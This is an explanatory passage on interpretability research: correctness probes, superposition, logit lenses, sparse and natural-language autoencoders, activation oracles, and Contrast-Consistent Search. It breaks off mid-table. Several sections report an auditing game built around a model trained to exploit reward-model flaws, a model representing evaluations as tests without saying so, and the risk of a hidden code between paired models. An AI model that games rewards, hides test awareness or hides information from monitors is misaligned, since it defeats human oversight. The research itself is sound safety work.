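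In the main experiment, a model answers a question from a mathematics, science or general-knowledge test. The experimenters then show it the question and its answer and ask, "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." They record the last layer's hidden state just before the reply. To build a probe, they average the states for right answers and for wrong answers separately, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new state scores higher the further it lies along that direction.

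On questions outside its training data, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.815 across 14 combinations of model and test. When the experimenters changed "correct" to "incorrect" in the question and applied the same probe, its AUROC fell to 0.650.

A hidden layer with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose the first unit is 1 when the proposed answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. The second is 1 when the model is about to output "Yes" and −1 when it is about to output "No". If the model makes no mistakes, the states are:

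| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it correct?" | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| "Is it incorrect?" | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe fitted to the top row has the direction (2, 2), because the two units predict a right answer equally well. It gives every state in the bottom row a score of 0, because the units cancel. If the second unit had a larger range than the first, the probe would rank wrong answers above right ones there.

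The remedy is to compare the two rows, which doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Subtracting the bottom state from the top one gives (0, 2) in one column and (0, −2) in the other, so only the second unit depends on the instruction. Removing that unit from the probe leaves (2, 0), which gives right answers a score of 2 and wrong answers −2 in both rows.

Jang and colleagues apply the same idea to real hidden states:

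1. They record the states for the same input under two different instructions and subtract one from the other.
2. They repeat this for many inputs and subtract the average difference, which leaves only the changes that vary from one input to the next.
3. They use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, and keep the leading directions that two halves of the data agree on. There are typically eight.
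4. They remove the probe's component along each of these directions. If w is the probe's direction and the columns of E are the eight directions, the new probe is (I − EEᵀ)w, where I is the identity matrix.

The instruction pairs include different response formats, such as "True" or "False" and "A" or "B". They also include affirmative and negated questions from two other tasks, judging whether one statement follows from another and whether a response is safe. They leave out the negated question about correctness, so it remains a fair test. Finding the eight directions requires no labels, but fitting the original probe does.

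The table gives AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones. The new probe is fitted separately to each instruction. The last column gives the AUROC for the model's own answer, measured by the logit difference between the two permitted responses.

| Instruction | Original probe | After removal | New probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct?", Yes or No | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.788 |
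| "Incorrect?", Yes or No | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| "Correct?", with "No" for correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| "Correct?", with "False" for correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| "Correct?", with "0" for correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

Removing these eight directions brings the probe close to the best that this simple kind of probe can do under each instruction. Removing eight random directions has no effect.

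The model and the original probe tended to fail in different places, as expected from the two-unit example. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-14B handled the negated question well, and the AUROC of its own answers stayed at about 0.85. The original probe fell to 0.174, far below chance, because the model now output "No" for right answers. After removal, the probe reached 0.829. On MMLU, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed to reverse its answers, so their AUROC fell to 0.351. Its hidden state had changed little, and the original probe still reached 0.733.

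### A judgment, or only information about the right answer?

The probe learned from the test's answer key, so its success shows that the hidden state contains information about which answers are right, but not that the model has judged them. Some of that information is present before anyone asks for a judgment. A probe fitted at the end of the proposed answer, before the question about correctness, already reached 0.741. A probe fitted just after that question reached 0.812, and the score just before the reply was higher than the score at the end of the proposed answer in all 14 combinations. Asking for a judgment therefore adds information, but most of what the probe uses was already there.

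Jang and colleagues also intervened in the network by adding the probe's direction to the hidden state three quarters of the way through the layers. They measured the change in the logit difference between the response meaning "correct" and the one meaning "incorrect". When the responses were "Yes" and "No", each standard deviation of the states along that direction raised the difference by 2.39. Random directions had almost no effect. Moving from one standard deviation below the normal state to one above it raised the share of "correct" answers by only 9.3 percentage points.

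This is better evidence of a judgment than the AUROC because it shows that the direction can influence the reply, though it might do so partly by promoting a particular word. The results with letters allow a rough check. One unit raised the difference by 1.30 when A meant "correct" and by 0.46 when B did. Splitting these figures as Huang splits b gives about 0.88 toward the response that means "correct" and 0.42 toward the letter A, so the direction does more than promote a letter. Nearer the output, nine tenths of the way through the layers, the effect changed sign when B meant "correct", so the push toward A was stronger there than the push toward "correct".

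The main weakness is that the interventions used the original probe's direction, not the direction left after the method removes what it treats as mere expression. In the last layer, the removed part accounts for about half of the original direction's squared length, so it may produce some of the effect on the reply. The interventions also did not include the negated question.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to the model's own view, Jang and colleagues fitted a probe to the model's "Yes" and "No" answers to the ordinary question rather than to the answer key, and removed the same eight directions. They then applied the probe to hidden states recorded under the negated question. The probe predicted the model's answer to the ordinary question with a median AUROC of 0.924, but its upcoming answer to the negated question with only 0.675. On inputs where the two answers contradicted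 each other, the median AUROC for the ordinary answer was 0.953.

Information about the right answer probably couldn't explain this result on its own. The models' ordinary answers were often wrong, with an AUROC of only 0.788 against the answer key, so a signal that only tracked the key should predict those answers less well. The hidden state under the negated question seems to contain the judgment the model would have given if asked plainly, including any mistakes.

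Results from different layers support the same conclusion. Halfway through the network, the original kind of probe worked almost equally well for the ordinary question (0.786) and the negated one (0.783). Nine tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 on the ordinary question and 0.632 on the negated one. We would expect this if the model first assesses the answer and later turns the assessment into a word.

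Jang and colleagues claim only a separation in the hidden state, and don't claim to explain how the model computes its reply. The hidden state can contain a signal that matches the model's usual opinion even if the later layers don't use it. One could test this directly by pushing the hidden state along the remaining direction under both questions. If that direction carries the judgment the model acts on, the same push should make "Yes" more likely after "Is it correct?" and "No" more likely after "Is it incorrect?".

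## Why can hidden units not be read the way output units are?

Some networks represent each answer as a pattern across many output units, so no single unit stands for an answer. People can still read these outputs with a codebook that lists the pattern for each answer. A hidden layer may use an equally orderly code, but interpreters aren't given a codebook for it.

### Output layers that need a codebook

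In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained NETtalk, a network that turns written English into speech sounds. It takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. Of its 26 output units, 21 stand for features of pronunciation and 5 for stress and syllable boundaries. The code for the sound "b" has a 1 on three units: Voiced, Labial (made with the lips) and Stop (made by briefly blocking the air). The code for "p" has a 1 on Labial and Stop only. This is a distributed representation, because each sound's code uses several units and each unit is used in the codes of several sounds.

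Even with a codebook, somebody has to choose a rule for matching the outputs to a code. Picking the most active unit (argmax) doesn't work here, since Labial could be the highest unit for both "b" and "p". Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead treated the 26 outputs as a vector and chose the sound whose code made the smallest angle with it. Suppose Labial is at 0.9, Stop at 0.8, Voiced at 0.4 and every other unit at 0. The angle is about 17 degrees to the code for "b" and 19 degrees to the code for "p", so the answer is "b". Choosing the nearest code by straight-line distance would give "p", which is 0.46 away, while "b" is 0.64 away. They found that the distance rule was slightly more accurate overall.

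Each of NETtalk's output units has a meaning that a phonetician would recognise, but a code's units don't need such meanings. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995) compares two codes for recognising digits. The first has six units with meanings such as "contains a vertical line". The code for 4 is 110000. An output of 110001 is read as 4 because it differs from that code in one unit and from every other digit's code in at least two. But the codes for 4 and 5 differ in only one unit, so a single error can turn a 4 into a 5.

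The second code has 15 units, and the codes for any two digits differ in at least seven of them, so a reader can recover the right digit after any three errors. The second unit is trained to output 1 for the digits 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9, which have no obvious common feature. On the NETtalk task, networks with an error-correcting code pronounced 74.9% of letters correctly, compared with 71.5% for networks with Sejnowski and Rosenberg's phonetic features.

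Which code goes with which sound hardly affects accuracy. Dietterich and Bakiri shuffled the assignment five times, using decision trees instead of networks, and accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 73.8%. The units of such a code can be read only with the list that matches codes to sounds. This list exists before training because the trainer uses it to write the targets.

### A hidden layer has no targets

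NETtalk also had 80 hidden units, and the training data contained no targets for them. For a typical letter, about 20% of them were highly active. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could clearly describe a few hidden units, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities.

They then compared networks trained from different random starting weights and could not find units in different networks that had the same function. But they did find a similarity in the activity of the whole hidden layer. When they averaged this activity for each of 79 letter-sound pairs and grouped similar patterns together, the patterns separated into vowels and consonants in all three networks they analysed.

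A small example shows how this can happen. Take a version of the sum network with two hidden units and no activation function. One hidden unit copies a, the other copies b, and P adds them up. We can plot the two hidden values as a point on a sheet of paper and rotate the sheet. The hidden values change, but if we rotate the output weights to match, P stays the same:

| Version | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | How P uses them | Hidden values for 3 and −5 | P |
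|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a | b | h₁ + h₂ | 3 and −5 | −2 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (a + b)/√2 | (b − a)/√2 | √2 × h₁ | −1.41 and −5.66 | −2 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | b | −a | h₁ − h₂ | −5 and −3 | −2 |

The same thing works for a layer of any size. Let x be the list of inputs, W₁ the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, so that the outputs are W₂W₁x. For any rotation matrix R, the transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation. If we replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, the outputs are

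W₂RᵀRW₁x = W₂W₁x

The three networks in the table give the same output for every input, yet the first hidden unit holds a in one, a multiple of the sum in another and b in the third. The task doesn't favour any of them. A penalty on large weights can fix the common level of two logits, but it doesn't favour any of these networks because rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

The output layer can't be rotated freely, because no later weights can undo the rotation and each output unit has its own target. For example, rotating the logits −2 and 2 clockwise by 90 degrees produces a tie at 2 and 2 and raises the loss from about 0.02 to 0.69, which training would correct.

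The argument applies almost exactly to some layers of large language models. Each stage of a transformer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and no activation function acts on the units of that total. Rotating the residual stream, along with all the weights that read from it or write to it, would leave the model's text unchanged. The usual normalisation step doesn't prevent this, because it divides the hidden state by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change, and any per-unit scaling can be folded into the next weights. The training algorithm Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, which may push training toward some rotations more than others, but the rotated model would still be just as good.

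### What an activation function changes

Rotation stops being harmless when a nonlinear function, such as ReLU (rectified linear unit), acts on each hidden unit separately. The sum network's original hidden units, h₁ and h₂, use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For the inputs 4 and 1, ReLU changes their values from 5 and −5 to 5 and 0, so P is 5.

Suppose we rotate by 45 degrees before ReLU and rotate back afterwards. The values 5 and −5 become 0 and −7.07, ReLU turns both into 0, and rotating back leaves them at 0. P and N are now tied, so the network no longer gives an answer.

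ReLU therefore makes single units special in a way that they aren't in a linear layer, and gives the value zero a special role, so it makes sense to ask what turns such a unit on. But we can't learn the answer from ReLU alone. We could also still reorder the hidden units, or double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it, without changing any output. Reordering would explain why the twelfth hidden unit in one copy of NETtalk does nothing like the twelfth in another, but not why Sejnowski and Rosenberg found no match anywhere in the layer. For that, the networks must have split the computation among their hidden units differently.

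ReLU also does not force each unit to have only one role. In the subtraction transformer, 270 neurons together tracked a − b, and one neuron can also have several roles.

### Three features in two units

A layer can even represent more features than it has units. Here is a layer with two units and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Active features | First unit | Second unit |
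|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

A negative value on the first unit could mean B, C or both. A positive value on the second could mean B alone or B together with A. A reader therefore cannot correctly label either unit as if it were the single output of a yes-or-no classifier.

A reader can still recover the features by using both units together. The reader scores each feature by multiplying each unit's value by the corresponding number in that feature's row and adding the two products. When only B is active, B scores 1 and the others score −0.5, which ReLU changes to 0. When A and B are both active, each scores 0.5 and C scores −1, so the reader identifies the right features but gets half their true strength.

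When active features have unequal strengths, the scores can miss one of them. If A has a strength of 2 and B has a strength of 1, the units are at 1.5 and 0.87, and B scores 0. If all three features are equally strong, both units are at 0, as they would be if no features were active. The scheme works well only when few features are active at once.

This is superposition, an idea that grew out of earlier work on distributed representations. Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning distributed representations of concepts* (1986), which Sejnowski and Rosenberg cite, describes a network that learned facts about two families. Its hidden units came to represent features that nobody had specified, such as a person's generation. Such a code uses several units to describe each person, but it need not have more features than units.

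Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens when a network has more features to represent than hidden units. Their networks compressed five features into two hidden units and then reconstructed them through a ReLU. When all five features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, and their directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues proposed that large networks do the same on a much larger scale, since most facts and concepts are irrelevant to most inputs.

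Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On this account, we can learn almost nothing from the combination, because the network could have packed its features in many other ways that work equally well.

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original examples, now disagrees, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that InceptionV1's later layers were muddled because of faults in its design. In a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated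 things.

Cammarata also thinks that many apparently mixed neurons started with one job and later gained related ones. For example, one neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs. By contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

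Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and related jobs. If it is right, neurons are much easier to read than most researchers believed. The residual stream would be no easier to read, because no activation function acts on its individual units. An interpreter would still have to examine each neuron to discover its job.

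### Reading a hidden state through the output units

Interpreters can work around the lack of a codebook for hidden units by using the output layer's. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the tokens' output vectors to the hidden state of an earlier layer instead of the last one. Multiplying each token's vector by that hidden state entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at that layer.

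Suppose a two-layer model has a hidden state with two units, and the output vectors are (1, 2) for "Yes" and (1, −1) for "No". The state after the first layer is (1.5, 1), which gives 3.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", so the lens shows a lead of 3 for "Yes". The second layer adds (−0.5, −0.4), which makes the final state (1, 0.6) and reduces the lead to 1.8.

Direct logit attribution divides the final lead among the parts of the model that produced it. Since the final state is a sum, so is the logit difference:

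| Source | Contribution to the state | Contribution to "Yes" minus "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First layer | (0.5, 1) | 3 |
| Second layer | (−0.5, −0.4) | −1.2 |
| Total | (1, 0.6) | 1.8 |

This example leaves out the normalisation step, which the interpreter treats in practice as a fixed scaling. Both methods still work if we rotate the hidden state and the output vectors, because every score stays the same. The scores depend on directions, not on single units.

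The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already uses the same directions as the last one. If later layers translate the state into different directions before it reaches the outputs, the lens gives noise or misleading tokens. The lens also finds only what the state would contribute to the next token. In the earlier example with one unit for whether an answer is right and another for the upcoming "Yes" or "No", it would pick up only the second unit. Direct logit attribution leaves out a layer's effects on later layers. The first layer may have caused the second layer to contribute −1.2, so removing the first layer need not lower the lead by 3.

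Researchers have tried to solve the first problem by fitting a translation for each layer. A recent version is the Jacobian lens, named after the table that lists how much each later value changes when each earlier value changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their version sorts hidden states into clusters, fits a table to each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice, this mostly means discarding bad clusters. It was better than the original lens at finding the intermediate results of a model's reasoning, although they present this as an early result.

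All these lenses describe a hidden state in terms of tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that this limits every interpretation to a weighted list of items from a fixed vocabulary. A state that represents a relation between two people, or a suspicion about the user, may have no suitable token.

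### Learning a codebook with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to work out the features from the hidden states alone. It turns a hidden state h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + b)

ĥ = W_d f + c

Training lowers the squared distance between h and ĥ and limits how many features are active, often by penalizing the sum of their strengths. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. For the layer with three features in two units, a successful autoencoder would find the three directions in the table and turn (−0.5, 0.87) into strengths of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

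The method assumes that features are directions, that they add up, and that few are active at once. It also returns numbered features without names, so a person or another language model has to name feature 4,217, for example, based on the text that activates it most strongly. A classifier's output units are trained to match a given list of labels, but these features are named only after training and weren't trained to represent anything in particular, so their names can be wrong.

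Early measurements showed how much an autoencoder can lose when it rebuilds a layer's hidden states. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's hidden states with the rebuilt ones makes a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed with the general point but warned that converting prediction losses into computing power is difficult.

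In 2025, the DeepMind team reported that simple linear probes recognised harmful requests better than probes built from autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. This comparison tested whether the features were useful, since an autoencoder that rebuilds states poorly might still find the features an interpreter needs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress directly.

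Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders in an auditing game in 2026. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model learned about the flaws from invented documents, and an automated auditor won if it discovered that the model had learned about them and was exploiting them.

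Giving the auditor a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits. In an earlier version of the game, autoencoders had helped when their training data included the invented documents. Interpreters usually don't have such documents when a model has an unknown fault, which puts them in a worse position.

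Autoencoders did better in a narrower investigation from the same work. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem, and the model drew on them more than on the tool's result. Here the interpreter knew roughly what to look for and could check the features against simple arithmetic.

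### Answering questions about a hidden state

A language model can also be used to read hidden states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's hidden states as part of their input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, a model had learned to get users to guess the word "tree" without saying it, and an oracle's answers identified both the aim of the game and the secret word. Oracles trained on a narrow set of tasks often worked on new ones, and more varied training improved them further.

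An oracle is much more flexible than a lens, but its answers are harder to check. One reason, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that a hidden state often contains enough information for an oracle to reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that alone. If a user has written "I am furious" and someone asks the oracle whether the user is angry, a correct "yes" shows little about what the model has computed. Questions that are easy to answer from the text therefore make an oracle look better than it is.

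The wording of the question also matters, as it does for written answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, and simple rewordings changed the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and a question about whether it had acted "out of ethical concern" gave different results. The oracles also produced confident explanations that were made up. Asking why a model gave an answer suggests that there was a reason, and an oracle can build a plausible one from that suggestion. These oracles had only simple training on one narrow set of questions, so better ones may be less fragile.

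### Describing a hidden state without a question

Natural language autoencoders remove the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study and train each for a different task:

- The verbalizer takes in one hidden state, in the place where it would normally take in a token, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to produce the original hidden state.

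Training lowers the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where h is the hidden state, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns directly from its error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a better reconstruction. As with a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to know beforehand what the hidden states contain, but here a description replaces the list of feature strengths.

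Both copies are first trained on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text leading up to each hidden state. Without this step, some training runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. After this step, the reconstructions accounted for about 30–40% of the variation in the hidden states, where 0% would be no better than always guessing the average state. Further training raised this to 60–80%. A description therefore omits much of the state, and the omitted part might include what an interpreter is looking for.

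A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, for instance by encoding information in the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by shuffling the points, rewording them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

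The descriptions nevertheless often contained false claims about the input text, and further training did not make these less frequent. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but also mentioned a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't name. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor can't be used to check individual claims.

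An interpreter can check a claim about the input by comparing it with the input, but has no such check for claims about what the model has inferred or is planning. Those claims are what make the method attractive. One alternative is to test whether changing a description has the expected effect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and pushed the hidden state in the corresponding direction, the poem changed accordingly about half the time.

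Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions helped in the auditing game. Auditors that had them but no access to the model's training data won 12–15% of the time, while auditors with other tools won less than 3% of the time. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the invented documents. This was no disadvantage to the auditor, which needed to find what the model had learned, but it means that a mention of the documents may have come partly from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the hidden state it was describing. The descriptions also depended on which layer the verbalizer read. At a later layer, they mentioned specific habits but not the reward models behind them.

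Anthropic also uses the descriptions to estimate how often a model represents a situation as a test without writing this down. The descriptions contained signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These percentages depend on another readout rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and counted the reply if a grading program found such a sign in any of them. Sampling 100 tokens would probably give higher percentages. The difference between tests and ordinary use is more informative than either percentage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for such comparisons.

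A natural language autoencoder takes too much computation to run everywhere, since it generates about 500 tokens for every hidden state it describes. But the need to read hidden states has grown. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read in the output. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted its effort from explaining networks completely to building tools that can help with safety soon. These include methods for monitoring a model through its hidden states, which Lindsey considers increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy. When the autoencoder's descriptions suggest a finding, Anthropic tries to confirm it by independent methods before fully trusting it.

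## Can a true-or-false signal inside a model be read without labels?

The probe for right and wrong answers described earlier learned from a test's answer key. Such a probe would be most useful where no answer key exists, for example to check a proof that nobody can follow. Human judges could supply the labels, but their labels would include their mistakes, so the probe might learn what people believe rather than what is true. Similarly, a model in training can learn to write convincing errors if raters reward answers that look right.

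One way around this, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to fit the probe to easy questions with known answers and hope that it also works on hard ones. Another is to use no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed the best-known method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, which holds whatever the answers are. Burns, Ye and colleagues expected few other signals in a network to be consistent in this way.

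### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The method starts with a list of yes-or-no questions without answers.

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One version is true and the other false, although nobody needs to know which.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the hidden state at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all the "No" states from each "No" state.
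4. Fit a linear probe with a sigmoid, which turns each hidden state into a probability that the text is true.

The third step, called normalization, removes the most obvious difference between the two versions, which is the word at the end. Suppose a hidden state has two units. The first is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and the second is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No":

| Text | Hidden state | After normalization |
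|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (1, 5) | (1, 0) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−1, −5) | (−1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (−1, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (1, −5) | (1, 0) |

The "Yes" states average (0, 5) and the "No" states average (0, −5), so subtracting each group's average leaves only the first unit. Without this step, a probe could read the second unit and rate every "Yes" as true and every "No" as false, which would be consistent but useless for telling which answers are correct.

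Let y be the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true, and n its probability that the "No" version is true. The loss for one question has two terms:

consistency = (y + n − 1)²

confidence = (the smaller of y and n)²

If y = 0.9 and n = 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. Both terms are necessary because a probe could get zero on the consistency term by always giving 0.5, or zero on the confidence term by always giving 0. Training lowers the average loss over all the questions. To answer a question, the reader takes the average of y and 1 − n, which is 0.85 in this example, and counts anything above 0.5 as "yes".

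Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models. Comparing the models' own scores for the two answers gave 67.2%, after an adjustment so that each answer was predicted equally often. Probes fitted with labels reached 83.7%.

They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd questions and answers, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of the output scores from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may not have been imitating the false answers, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. Still, the hidden state kept information that the output scores had partly lost.

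### The same loss for opposite answers

The loss does not determine the probe's polarity. Take a consistent probe, for which n = 1 − y. Its consistency term is zero, so its loss is the square of the smaller of y and 1 − y. Now replace every probability p with 1 − p. The new values are

y′ = 1 − y

n′ = 1 − n = y

The flip exchanges the two numbers, y and 1 − y, so they still add up to one and the consistency term is still zero. The confidence term is the square of the smaller number, so it doesn't change either, even though every answer is now the opposite.

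A linear probe can always make this flip by reversing the signs of all its weights and its bias, because the sigmoid of −x is 1 minus the sigmoid of x. In the example, one probe reads the first unit as it stands and another reads it with the sign reversed. Both put "cats: Yes" and "237: No" in one group and the other two texts in the other, and both have the same loss. Training finds one or the other, depending on the random starting weights.

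Real probes are rarely perfectly consistent, and flipping an inconsistent one can change the original loss. If y and n are both 0.4, the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Flipping the probe makes both 0.6, and the loss becomes 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. This preference for low probabilities doesn't help determine polarity, because it favours calling both versions false. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, remove it by using the smallest of y, n, 1 − y and 1 − n in the confidence term, so flipping any probe leaves the loss unchanged.

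Burns and colleagues acknowledged the ambiguity. They calculated the accuracy for both polarities and kept the higher one, which uses one bit of information from the answer key. It also raises the lowest possible score to 50%, since a probe that is right 30% of the time is scored as right 70% of the time.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets, they averaged about 75%. CCS did better, but comparing it with 50% would overestimate how much its training added. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95%, as in the best cases, still removes four fifths of the errors.

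### Finding out which group is true

The simplest way to find out which of a probe's two outputs means "true" is to label a few questions. If the probe is right 71% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority result from three labelled questions gives the wrong polarity about 20% of the time, and the majority from eleven does so about 7% of the time. A supervised probe needs many more labels. But the labels have to come from questions that people can answer, and the polarity might be different on the ones they can't.

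*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) reports that its software package for CCS avoids the sign ambiguity with "learnable Platt scaling parameters". In Platt scaling, the calibration method mentioned earlier, a negative multiplier would reverse the polarity. The paper does not state whether the fit uses labels. The fit could not settle the polarity by minimizing the CCS loss, since reversing the signs of the multiplier and the offset flips every probability. Platt scaling normally uses labels, as in pycalib's *PlattScaling*, which takes ground-truth labels as an input. CCS-Lib therefore probably uses a version of the first remedy.

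The third remedy, which Burns and colleagues suggest in an appendix, needs no labels. It combines statements with "and" or "or". Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group 1 and "22 + 59 = 237" in group 2, where one group is for true statements and the other for false ones. Even without knowing which group is which, we know that joining the two statements with "and" makes a false sentence and joining them with "or" makes a true one. If the probe puts the "and" sentence in group 2, group 2 is the false group.

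Swapping true and false leaves negation unchanged but turns "and" into "or", as happened to the AND gate when high and low swapped meanings. This is why "and" can reveal the polarity and negation can't. The method requires knowing what "and" means, but not the answer to any question. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

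Using compound sentences to tell which of a probe's two groups is "true" works only if the probe can also judge those sentences. *CCS on compound sentences*, a forum post that reports about 500 evaluations, found that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones in Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model. Results were somewhat better in Llama 3 70B. If a probe sorts compound sentences at random, the choice of which group to call "true" will be random too. An interpreter could combine results from many pairs of statements, but this would not correct a systematic error, such as a tendency to put all long sentences in one group.

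### Other features that satisfy the loss

Settling the polarity helps only if the two groups are true and false statements in the first place. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss gives no guarantee of this. Take any feature that sorts questions into two kinds, for instance whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for one kind and 0 for the other, and consider a probe with

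y = h

n = 1 − h

The probe's two outputs always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. No probe can get a lower loss, even one that tracks the truth perfectly.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. With the corrected loss, flipping y and n for a single question leaves that question's loss unchanged. We can therefore take any probe and any pattern of answers, flip y and n wherever the probe's answer differs from the pattern, and get a probe that follows the pattern with the same total loss. For ten questions, there are 1,024 possible patterns. The polarity ambiguity is the special case in which we flip all ten.

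CCS may still find the truth despite these theorems, because a linear probe can produce only some of the patterns, and training tends to find some more easily than others. When CCS does find it, the reason must lie in the model, the prompt or the training method, since other patterns would give an equally low loss.

### The "banana" experiment

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They made two versions of each film review in a set, one stating that the review was positive and one stating that it was negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. They gave these texts to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

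A probe can't satisfy the loss by detecting "Banana" alone, because both versions of a review end with the same word and would get the same probability. It can do so by detecting a combination of words:

| End of the text | Probability from the probe |
|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1 |
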